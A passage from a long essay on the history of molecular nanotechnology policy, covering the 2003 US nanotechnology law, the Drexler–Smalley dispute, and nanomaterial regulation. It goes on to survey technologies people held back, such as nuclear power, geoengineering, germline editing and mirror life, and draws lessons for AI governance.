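No government imposed the ban on molecular nanotechnology (MNT) research that Joy had wanted, and none made rules for MNT. Governments spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology in the 2000s, but nearly all of it went to nanomaterials and other nanoscale science. The safety rules they later wrote cover nanomaterials. The United States came closest to addressing replicators, with a 2003 law that ordered a study of them.

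### The options in 2003

While Congress was preparing that law, the law professor Glenn Reynolds compared three policies in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*: a ban, a military monopoly, and light regulation of civilian research. Reynolds had helped draft the Foresight Guidelines.

He thought a ban would fail partly because nobody could define its target well. A ban on assemblers alone would leave almost all the research leading up to them legal and drive only the last steps underground. A broader ban would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would also struggle to detect a secret project, because researchers mostly used computers and scanning-probe microscopes, some of them homemade, and needed nothing as conspicuous as a uranium enrichment plant. That was true of the research in 2003, but two more decades of work with such microscopes have not brought anyone close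 to an assembler, and a project big enough to build one might be much easier to find.

A military monopoly on nanotechnology would have copied the American treatment of nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information is "born classified", or secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. Reynolds retells the case of a scientist who wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953 to ask for a secure safe to protect weapons calculations he had done in his own laboratory. He had no security clearance, so the law forbade him to possess his own results. Reynolds expected more cases like this in nanotechnology, because far more people had the relevant knowledge. He also thought secret projects would be less safe, since fewer outsiders could find faults, and he disliked the idea of Pentagon officials deciding who received a cure for cancer.

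Reynolds preferred rules like those for recombinant DNA. Laboratories would have to contain their replicators and make them depend on something not found in nature. Governments might license the people who worked with the riskiest devices, and professional ethics would provide much of the remaining control. He wanted regulators to move in small steps because strict rules can defeat their own purpose. The American workplace safety agency had such demanding standards for toxic chemicals that it had controlled only ten of them, and tougher standards for new cars encourage people to keep driving dirtier old ones.

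### What Congress asked for

President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* on 3 December 2003. It gave a firmer legal basis to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which had coordinated federal research since 2000. Congress authorised nearly $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years, of which the Environmental Protection Agency was to get less than $25 million, or about 0.7 per cent.

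In 2003, Congress told the programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

It also ordered two one-time studies from the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies. One had to judge "the technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly" as a way of making materials and tiny devices. The other had to assess whether responsible development needed "standards, guidelines, or strategies", and Congress listed six subjects for it:

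- "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices";
- the release of such machines in natural environments;
- encryption;
- the development of defensive technologies;
- the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence;
- its use in developing artificial intelligence.

Somebody in Congress had evidently listened to Drexler's circle, whose proposals for controlling replicators included both encryption and defensive technologies.

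The wording of the feasibility study was less favourable to supporters of MNT, because it called for a study of self-assembly. In self-assembly, molecules move at random until they settle into a stable arrangement, as water molecules do when they form ice. An assembler would instead put each molecule in a chosen place, so the study could leave the feasibility of MNT unexamined. According to *Molecular manufacturing* (2010), the House of Representatives had originally described a "Study on molecular manufacturing", and the idea of examining the subject at all had met strong opposition.

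Supporters of MNT noticed the change within days. The website Nanotechnology Now warned that the omission might leave people unprepared, according to 2012Rocky's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*. An article in The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians believed they were investing in Drexler's vision, while the industry was aiming for products more like stain-free trousers. A later article in the magazine complained that virtually all the money had gone to more ordinary research, and quoted a Republican senator who had compared nanotechnology to building a sculpture atom by atom. The magazine sympathised with Drexler, but the senator's remark supports its point that some legislators expected molecular manufacturing.

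### Drexler against Smalley

Two days before Bush signed the law, *Chemical & Engineering News* published the last exchange in a dispute over whether assemblers could work. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the opponents as two of nanotechnology's biggest advocates. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule and wanted generous funding for the field.

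Smalley had opened the dispute in a 2001 article in *Scientific American*. He argued that an assembler would have to control perhaps a dozen atoms at once, because a chemical reaction involves all the atoms near its site. It would need a finger for each atom, and since the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might stay bonded to its finger. The Foresight Institute quotes his conclusion that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers".

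Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assembler would hold one reactive molecule on the end of a tool and press it against the right spot on the workpiece, where ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction. Enzymes and ribosomes also bring molecules together in the right position without fingers.

Smalley accepted that a machine could do precise chemistry with something like an enzyme, but he objected that enzymes work in water, where chemistry cannot make steel, crystalline silicon or most of the other hard materials people build machines from. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water, by positioning molecules mechanically. Smalley thought this abandoned the only kind of precise molecular assembly anyone had seen working, and he doubted that pressing two molecules together would reliably produce the intended reaction.

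Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because his designs did not use them. Smalley's second objection was stronger. Ribosomes are weak evidence that diamond can be built in a vacuum, and Drexler had calculations but no experiments to show that it could. The article in The New Atlantis claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. Critics could reply that the burden of proof was on Drexler, and that he had to build something to meet it.

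Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, took a position between the two in *What biology does and doesn't prove about nanotechnology*. He thought the argument from biology was a good reason to expect radical nanotechnology of some kind, but doubted that it would look the way its advocates had described. Cells run on soft, wet machines that use random motion and stickiness, both of which would hinder small versions of ordinary machinery.

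A working arm would also solve only part of the problem. Zyvex Labs, a company that works on atomically precise manufacturing, expects the system that coordinates billions of assembler components to need at least as much development as the arm.

Money and public opinion, as well as chemistry, influenced the dispute. Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children with talk of self-replicating robots, and each man thought the other's account of nanotechnology endangered public support for research. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) reported that many scientists dismissed nanorobots as science fiction. Drexler later wrote that in the United States molecular manufacturing "became a taboo subject for a decade". He had a stake in the matter, having lost the funding, but the change in the House's wording is consistent with his account.

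### What the expert reviews found

The committee that wrote the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) decided to go beyond the question Congress had asked. It concluded that self-assembly can already produce materials and simple devices, such as medical sensors, but that it is unlikely to work for complex products because it has no way of correcting mistakes. If each joining of two parts goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance that a product of *n* parts has no faults is about

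(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one part in a million is faulty, the chance that a product has no faulty parts is 99.9 per cent for a thousand parts, 37 per cent for a million and 0.005 per cent for ten million. Real factories avoid this problem by removing bad parts at each stage. A nanofactory could do the same while joining small blocks into larger ones, but that would no longer be simple self-assembly.

The committee therefore also considered molecular manufacturing. To make large objects, the machines would need a very low error rate, very high speed and nearly perfect energy efficiency. The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, which later reached space, and to current studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It concluded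 that the eventual performance of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

The National Academies' nanotechnology report recommended funding experiments that could test the theory of molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed this as good by Washington's standards. The recommendation did not lead to a focused federal programme.

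The committee interpreted the study of responsible development much more narrowly. It concentrated on toxicity and the environment, and wrote that ethical and social questions were not central to its deliberations. The National Research Council's summary contains no recommendation on self-replicating machines, encryption, defensive technologies or AI, although Congress had listed all four. Congress later changed the reviews from every three years to every four, but the order to study self-replicating machines is still in the US Code.

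Experts in Britain reached a similar position sooner. At a workshop described in the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some were more concerned about nanotubes and other nanoparticles, which might harm people in unpredictable ways. The full report, the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, followed in July 2004. Its summary explains that the report uses the plural "nanotechnologies" because the activities have nothing in common except their tiny scale. The report found no sign that anyone knew how to build a self-replicating machine, and advised regulators to deal with nanoparticles first.

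This was sensible advice for a regulator in 2004, because workers were already handling nanoparticles and no replicators existed to inspect. But the committees left nobody responsible for monitoring whether the longer-term danger was getting closer.

### Nanomaterials and existing chemical law

In two studies that the National Research Council's committee discussed, toxicologists put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats and found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary soot particles. Published papers on older kinds of fine particle outnumbered those on engineered nanomaterials by about a hundred to one. In the 2006 budget, federal agencies planned to spend $38.5 million on health and environmental risks, a little under 4 per cent of their nanotechnology spending. The campaign group Environmental Defense wanted $100 million a year for at least seven years.

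Regulators tried to apply existing laws to the new materials. The main American law on chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act, requires companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they manufacture a new substance, and defines a substance by its molecular identity. Silver nanoparticles have the same molecular identity as ordinary silver, so a company could treat them as an existing chemical even though they behave differently. The EPA confirmed in 2008 that small size alone does not make a substance new, but it treated carbon nanotubes as new because of their molecular structure. The Food and Drug Administration might not know that a product contained nanomaterials unless the manufacturer chose to mention them.

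The EPA first tried a voluntary scheme, asking companies for information about their nanomaterials from January 2008. Within a year, 29 had replied. The agency estimated that their replies left out about 90 per cent of the different nanomaterials likely to be on sale. In 2017, 12 years after its first public meeting on the subject, it required companies to report once on the nanomaterials they made.

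The European Union required more of companies. Under REACH, its general law on chemicals, manufacturers must assess and register a substance before they sell more than a tonne of it a year. Since 2013 cosmetics makers have had to mark nanomaterials in their ingredient lists, and since 2020 REACH has required specific information about nanoscale forms of a chemical.

These rules needed a definition of a nanomaterial. In 2011 the European Commission recommended that a material should generally count as one if at least half its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Officials chose 100 nanometres because laboratories can measure it, not because toxicity changes suddenly at that size. Drafters of AI laws similarly use training compute as a rough sign of what a model can do. Neither measure would help with MNT, since a nanofactory is dangerous because of what it can make,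 whatever the size of its parts.

### Why nobody built MNT

Three explanations are possible: people held back because of the danger, nobody paid for the work, or it was too hard. The table lists what would count as evidence for each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Letters, grant reviews or memoirs in which people able to do the work refused it because of the danger | No case has come to light |
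| Lack of money | A properly funded project that reaches its milestones | No large project aimed directly at an assembler has been made public |
| Technical difficulty | A properly funded project that keeps failing at the same step | Small projects have made slow progress |

Restraint is the weakest explanation for why molecular nanotechnology (MNT) was not developed. Most of the people who took its dangers seriously, including Drexler and the drafters of the Foresight Guidelines, wanted it developed. Fear did have an indirect effect, because scientists and officials kept their distance from MNT partly to stop concern about gray goo from reducing public support for other work called nanotechnology. But they were trying to protect funding, and most of them thought assemblers were impossible. This is evidence against listing MNT as a success for caution in surveys of abandoned technologies.

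Molecular manufacturing received little funding. Phoenix estimated that spending on it in 2014 was less than a thousandth of the American government's nanotechnology budget. In 2008 a British research council awarded about $3 million over five years to Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, to test proposals by Freitas and Merkle for building diamond with a microscope tip. Nobody has since reported building a diamond structure this way, but the grant was much too small to settle whether the idea works.

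American politics cannot be the whole reason for the shortage. In 2005 Japan, the European Union and the United States were each spending about a billion dollars a year on nanoscale research, and Reynolds mentions a $200 million Japanese programme that was under way by 1992. A taboo in Washington did not bind the other governments, yet none of them is known to have started a large project to build an assembler. Their advisers probably saw no clear first step to fund. The National Research Council's committee similarly wrote that Drexler's arguments did not yet amount to a research plan, and that building the structures he described would take tools that did not exist.

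Difficulty and lack of money therefore reinforced each other. The best way to find out which mattered more would be to fund one demanding milestone, such as assembling a small block of covalently bonded material by mechanical placement, and publish the error rate and cost of each attempt. If both fell steadily as the team gained experience, lack of money had been the main obstacle. If they stayed high after several well-equipped teams had tried, Smalley was probably closer to the truth.

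### The research in 2025 and 2026

In 1981 Drexler expected engineers to begin by designing proteins, then use them to build machines that could position reactive molecules, and use those machines to build better ones. Designing proteins proved extremely hard, which held up the plan. Drexler's *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* argues that deep learning has removed this obstacle, through programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape, and newer models that propose proteins with a desired shape.

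David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on protein design, and in 2025 his group reported newly designed enzymes that carry out a reaction in several steps. But an enzyme repeats one reaction on whatever suitable molecules drift into it, while an assembler would have to perform a long series of different operations in a programmed order. Drexler accepts that the chain of developments still needed "remains long" and would take several more generations of materials and devices. He also thinks MNT matters less than he once thought, because AI applied to robotics and research could have broadly similar effects without it.

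The older objections apply to this plan too. Smalley pointed out that proteins work in water, and Jones's argument implies that better protein design will lead to better soft machines, which may never turn into the hard, dry factory of Drexler's later designs. Engineers also cannot work out from a protein's shape how fast, accurate or efficient a factory built from such parts would be, and the National Research Council's committee thought nobody could predict these quantities.

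Other researchers are trying to place atoms directly. A long-standing problem is that scanning-probe microscope operators usually do not know the exact arrangement of atoms at the tip. In 2025 CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that has worked with Freitas and Merkle, reported using specially designed molecules on a silicon surface both to image the tip and to react with it. The team repeatedly removed single hydrogen atoms from the tip. This is mechanically controlled chemistry of roughly the kind that Smalley doubted, but it is one simple reaction, while Drexler's assembler would perform a million operations a second.

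Quantum computing shows what steady funding can achieve. In 2004 Australian researchers placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. By the end of 2025, scientists in the same research effort had built a working 11-qubit processor from a handful of such atoms. Going from one atom to a few took about two decades, in a crystal that other processes had already made. In 2006 the National Research Council's committee calculated, as an extrapolation rather than a forecast, that industry would reach atomic scale in about 40 years if chip-makers kept halving their smallest features every five years or so.

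### Early rules and late rules

People debated rules for molecular nanotechnology before the technology existed, while most binding rules for general-purpose AI came after hundreds of millions of people had started using it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Union's AI Act placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has a measure, SB 315.

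The European Commission proposed the AI Act early, in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those during the negotiations. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses, the core of the original proposal, to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies now have longer to prepare for these rules than for any others in the Act.

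Rules written early can be aimed at the wrong target, as the Foresight Guidelines' detailed requirements for replicators were. Regulation of nanomaterials started late. Hundreds of products were on sale before regulators knew how to test them, and companies that already had customers had little reason to volunteer information. AI developers have more customers and far more money, but their regulators can study working systems and real incidents, which nobody drafting rules for molecular nanotechnology could do.

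Several writers have looked to nanotechnology for lessons about AI. *Navigating Advanced Technology Transitions* (2023), by Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley of Arizona State University, recommends that AI developers involve people from outside the technical field early, as the nanotechnology community did. This idea was already current in 2003, when Vicki Colvin, a nanotechnologist at Rice University, told Congress that the makers of genetically modified crops had gone from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt" because they had not shared enough safety data. She preferred the example of the Human Genome Project, which set aside 5 per cent of its annual budget for ethical, legal and social questions.

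Nanotechnology avoided the public hostility that genetically modified crops met. Early engagement may have helped, but many people also never heard much about nanotechnology. Openness did not make people content with self-regulation. When researchers gave citizens in Cleveland, Dallas and Spokane information about nanotechnology in 2005, the participants worried that voluntary standards would not be enough to manage the risks.

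Microsoft commissioned Jennifer Dionne, a materials scientist at Stanford University, to write about nanoscience for its study of how other fields test for risk. The two early animal studies of nanotubes show why testing is hard. One used three kinds of nanotube, made by different methods and containing different metal residues, and the other used a soot in which the tubes stuck together in clumps. Scientists could not easily tell which property caused the harm or compare the results. People who evaluate AI have the same difficulty when two laboratories test a model with different instructions, tools or time limits, or when the developer updates it between tests.

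These lessons come from regulating nanomaterials, not from controlling molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has had to do. When a nanoparticle makes some workers or animals ill, regulators can study those cases before tightening the rules. The same approach suits AI systems that give bad medical advice or treat job applicants unfairly, but it does not suit accidents so large that there would be no chance to learn from them.

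## The historical record of technologies held back

Nobody has had to hold back molecular nanotechnology (MNT), so evidence on whether people can give up a technology they want has to come from other fields. Two research projects have collected cases of technological restraint with AI in mind. Restraint here means delaying, limiting or abandoning a technology that some actor had reason to want. The last condition excludes technologies that were given up because they were useless, but it is the hard part of the definition to check.

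### Maas's survey

Matthijs Maas, who studied AI governance at the University of Cambridge, described his survey in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Maas put the collection at about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis. He separates technologies that arrived late from technologies that somebody deliberately dropped, and gives six explanations for late arrival:

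- Nobody noticed an easy improvement. People had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.
- Inventors misunderstood the law. For centuries the English left mechanised sawmills alone because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.
- Local tastes differed. American drivers gave up electric cars in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine.
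- Rulers intervened, as when the Tokugawa shoguns of Japan banned firearms for 250 years.
- Officials fought each other, which delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's long-range missiles.
- Earlier choices drew money and equipment elsewhere. This may have held back neural networks, the basis of today's AI, by decades.

Some of these explanations are doubtful. Poor batteries explain the decline of electric cars at least as well as ideas about masculinity do, and Japanese farmers kept using guns against wild animals throughout the supposed ban. Weavers who never thought of a flying shuttle also did not choose to hold it back.

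Cases of deliberate restraint are closer to what an AI policy would need. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War, though Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes that technology as limited and unreliable.

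Maas acknowledges that the motives varied. Some officials thought a technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. Others were caught up in political instability or infighting. He found only "a few cases" in which people seem to have held back because of risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. The 160 cases are therefore leads to follow up, and far fewer than 160 resemble the relinquishment Joy asked for.

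He also thinks that surveys like his undercount restraint. People remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, but mostly forget the machines that were never built. Later writers may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. This is a fair point, but it is just as easy to overcount restraint, because a project that failed for dull reasons can later look like one that somebody wisely declined. Only records of the decision can show which happened, so a few well-documented cases are more useful than a long list.

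### The AI Impacts project

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, chose the narrower approach. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if some actor might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect that actor, such as risks to distant people or ethical objections. This excludes a company that drops a product because it would lose money.

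The group searches for candidate technologies, chooses a promising one and answers a standard set of questions about it, including how much value people gave up and what made them resist it. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger published three case studies in March 2023.

One form of geoengineering would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year directly and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists proposed it in 1974, and no country has tried it.

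Climate scientists held back geoengineering research, mostly without any law. Until 2006, a taboo limited publication to one or two papers a year. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, then broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments met stronger resistance. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, funding agencies tended to follow their advice, and environmental groups campaigned against particular tests, allying with indigenous groups where they could. Researchers tried to run two stratospheric experiments between 2010 and 2023, but neither took place. Because opponents had stopped the tests, nobody could measure the risks of geoengineering, and governments were unwilling to use it with its risks unmeasured.

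Geoengineering was less tempting to any one country than the trillions suggest. By the same study's estimate, a large country acting alone would gain on the order of $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the worldwide benefit. Experts also disagree about whether geoengineering would bring any benefit. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that more than 40 of them warned in September 2025 that it was extremely unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous. If they are right, governments turned down something that was not worth having. The resistance is also weakening. In 2025, a British government agency agreed to fund a programme that includes small outdoor experiments.

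AI Impacts' second study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), covers nuclear power, which some countries embraced and others rejected. France adopted it after the 1973 oil crisis, without a parliamentary debate, and gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it. Three other countries held it back by different means:

- Italian voters rejected it in a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94 per cent of voters turned down a plan to build new ones.
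- German protests against a single plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement and helped to create the Green Party. No company started building a reactor after 1982. Angela Merkel's government decided after Fukushima to close the existing ones, and the last shut in April 2023.
- American opponents never won a national ban, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. Apart from two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the country has completed no reactor begun after 1978.

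Heninger estimated what the American rules cost by supposing that a fifth of the country's electricity, about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, moved from coal to nuclear power that was $20 a megawatt-hour cheaper:

0.2 × 4 × 10⁹ MWh × $20/MWh = $16 billion a year.

The switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. But the $20 saving assumes that better rules would let American builders come close to South Korean costs. Coal's share of American electricity also fell from 45 per cent in 2010 to 20 per cent in 2022, mainly because of cheap natural gas, so there is less coal left to replace. Replacing gas with nuclear power would save little money and about 2,000 lives a year.

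The German figures are more reliable because economists have studied the closures directly. Shutting half the plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year. The benefit, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth about $0.2 billion.

The third study, by AI Impacts (2023), is about human challenge trials, in which doctors give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. Because the exposure is deliberate, these trials need fewer people and less time than ordinary ones. After scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated, Congress passed a law in 1974 that created institutional review boards, which decide whether medical research is ethical. A board gets the blame if it approves a study that goes wrong, but little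 credit if it approves one that saves lives, so it has good reason to be cautious.

Review boards have slowed challenge trials without stopping them. PharmaVoice reports that about 30 begin each year, or 2 per cent of infectious disease trials. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in a challenge trial, but the first one began only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

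Heninger estimated that a challenge trial would have taken two months, compared with four for the last stage of ordinary testing. Over 25 months, the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion and killed more than a million people there. At that average rate, the two months saved would account for $0.8–1.8 trillion and roughly 100,000 deaths. When he instead compared monthly deaths before and after vaccines became available, he estimated that only 20,000 lives would have been saved. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a separate estimate that challenge trials would have saved between one and eight months.

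The two-month saving depends on the preparation being finished by July 2020. Researchers must first grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose, which by Heninger's own account takes at least eight months. If they had begun in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, they would have been ready in September and finished in November, about when the ordinary trials reported, so they would have saved almost no time. Saving time would have required preparing before the pandemic or skipping some of the preparation.

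AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* also raises a doubt about all three cases, its largest, over who stood to gain. Cleaner air and an earlier end to a pandemic benefit everybody, but a power company or a drug maker can charge for only part of that benefit, so the companies' incentive might have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nanotechnology as a plausible case that the group has not investigated. MNT would probably fail the project's test, since hardly anyone with the money to attempt an assembler expected to gain from it.

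### Human germline editing

Editing the genes of a human embryo changes the germline, so the person's descendants can inherit the change. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports that 70 countries have laws against such editing. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

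In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, using CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Scientists condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on the practice, perhaps for five years, after which each country would decide for itself. The group included two pioneers of CRISPR and Paul Berg, who had helped to organise the pause on recombinant DNA 45 years earlier. In 2025 three organisations working on cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium.

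The restraint failed to prevent the first births but seems to have prevented imitation, as no other scientist is known to have produced an edited baby. It has also required fairly little sacrifice. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos it sometimes caused large unintended changes or even the loss of a whole chromosome. Couples who carry a genetic disease could also usually take the safer course of creating several embryos by IVF, testing them and implanting a healthy one.

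Both reasons are now weakening. Base editing, a newer method, changes one letter of DNA at a time, and two studies in 2026 used it on human embryos with much greater precision. Amander Clark, a reproductive biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that six years earlier she had considered the idea "a non-starter". She now thinks it could become possible, although scientists still see serious obstacles.

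Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* identified three start-ups that aim to edit embryos. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes her laboratory in New York, where scientists test gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos. American law permits this research but doesn't allow an edited embryo to be used to start a pregnancy. If the method proves safe, parents and investors will want it, and well over a hundred countries have no law against it. The restraint will therefore come under much more pressure in the next decade than it did in the last.

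### Mirror life

Many molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but organisms use only one. DNA is right-handed, while proteins consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems recognise pathogens largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance. The viruses that limit populations of ordinary bacteria could not attack it.

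Mirror life is the closest real parallel to gray goo, because mirror organisms would copy themselves and have no natural enemies. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about them in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Several of the scientists had hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds after studying the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group thought the ability to create them was at least a decade away.

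They asked that nobody create a mirror organism without compelling evidence that it would not be especially dangerous, and that funders not pay for attempts. UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі* reports that the request also covers organisms with engineered safeguards. The scientists thus did not trust the kind of built-in limits that the designers of replicators relied on. They wanted work on single mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks these down slowly, which could make them useful as long-lasting drugs.

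Official interest in mirror life grew in 2026. In July, RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argued that governments cannot wait and manage the harms as they appear, because knowledge of how to make a mirror organism would spread quickly once one existed. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General also warned of possible catastrophe, and experts met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss regulation. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reported that Presidents Trump and Xi had been due to discuss a ban at their September summit. Neither government is known to have announced an agreement.

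The evidence of danger is still theoretical. KZ24 notes that British scientific advisers were uncertain about the danger, because the reversed molecules that would hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting cells. It would also be at a disadvantage because it could digest fewer of the nutrients around it.

Deciding where to stop research is also difficult. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* found no established way to decide which experiments to restrict. A mirror ribosome, for example, would help chemists make useful mirror proteins but also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Drexler had the same difficulty in mind when he wrote that biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps.

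Mirror life is better evidence of restraint than MNT is, because the people who asked for a halt were among those best able to do the work. But they acted early, when they had little to lose by stopping, and less than two years have passed. A biotechnology company one experiment away from a valuable product would find it much harder to stop.

### What follows for AI

AI Impacts concluded from its studies that human-level AI could be feasible and still not be created. The cases support this as a possibility, since German nuclear power alone is enough to refute the claim that people never give up a valuable technology.

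The two projects cannot show how likely restraint is, because both looked for technologies that people held back and neither counted the tempting technologies that people built. A fair estimate would start from a list of technologies that looked both valuable and dangerous at the time, drawn up without regard to whether people went on to build them.

The people who chose not to develop a technology also had less to gain from it than AI developers do. An oil company that paid for geoengineering would have shared the benefit with the whole world, whereas an AI company can charge for each use of its model. In 2023, AI Impacts cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign that investors expected to collect the value. Four technology companies have since planned to spend, together, about 70 times as much in a single year, much of it on AI.

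Much of the restraint was local, too. Italy's referendum did not stop France from building reactors, and Drexler objected to local bans on assemblers for the same reason. Limits in a leading country can still have wider effects. Reactors had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but AI Impacts argues that this learning slowed after about 1970 because regulation and opposition reduced the number of plants. AI might not follow the same pattern, because a company can improve a model privately before releasing anything. AI Impacts was very uncertain whether limits on the use of AI would slow the development of dangerous systems.

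Several of the technologies have also come back. Guerra and Khlaaf write in a report for the AI Now Institute that AI companies hope to get between five and fifty gigawatts of additional power from nuclear energy by 2028. Italy's government approved a draft law in 2025 that would let companies build reactors again. AI has come back too. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", which Maas includes in his list of abandoned projects. Neural networks now dominate the field after decades of neglect.

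Delaying a technology can be worthwhile even if the technology later returns. If people feared an accident and engineers used the delay to make reactors safer, the delay served its purpose. Most past technologies did harm roughly in proportion to how much of them people built, so a ban that prevented nine reactors out of ten also prevented about nine-tenths of the risk. But AI Impacts warned that one powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a ban as successful as any of these would not be enough.

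### The view that everything gets built

Some people think that all restraint is temporary. Bostrom's version of this view, the technological completion conjecture, is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. Sandberg discusses the conjecture at length.

Some historical examples support this. Leonardo da Vinci sketched a flying machine with a rotating screw about four centuries before helicopters arrived. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. But these examples have the same fault as the lists of restraint, because they include only old ideas that were eventually built, and nobody has counted the ones that weren't.

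Taken literally, the conjecture is false. Sandberg notes that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while resources and time are finite, so people will never build most of them. A defender can reply that only "important" and "basic" capabilities count. This rescues the conjecture but makes it harder to test, because anything still unbuilt might turn out to be unimportant. The conjecture also has no deadline, so no period of successful restraint could disprove it.

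The argument that every ban eventually fails assumes that the yearly risk of a violation does not shrink quickly towards zero. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody breaks a ban and builds the forbidden technology, the chance that nobody has done so after *t* years is 0.99ᵗ, which is 61 per cent after 50 years, 37 per cent after 100 and less than 1 per cent after 500. Any constant risk, however small, eventually makes a violation almost certain. But if the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade as the taboo strengthens or a substitute improves, the chance that nobody ever builds the technology is about 82 per cent.

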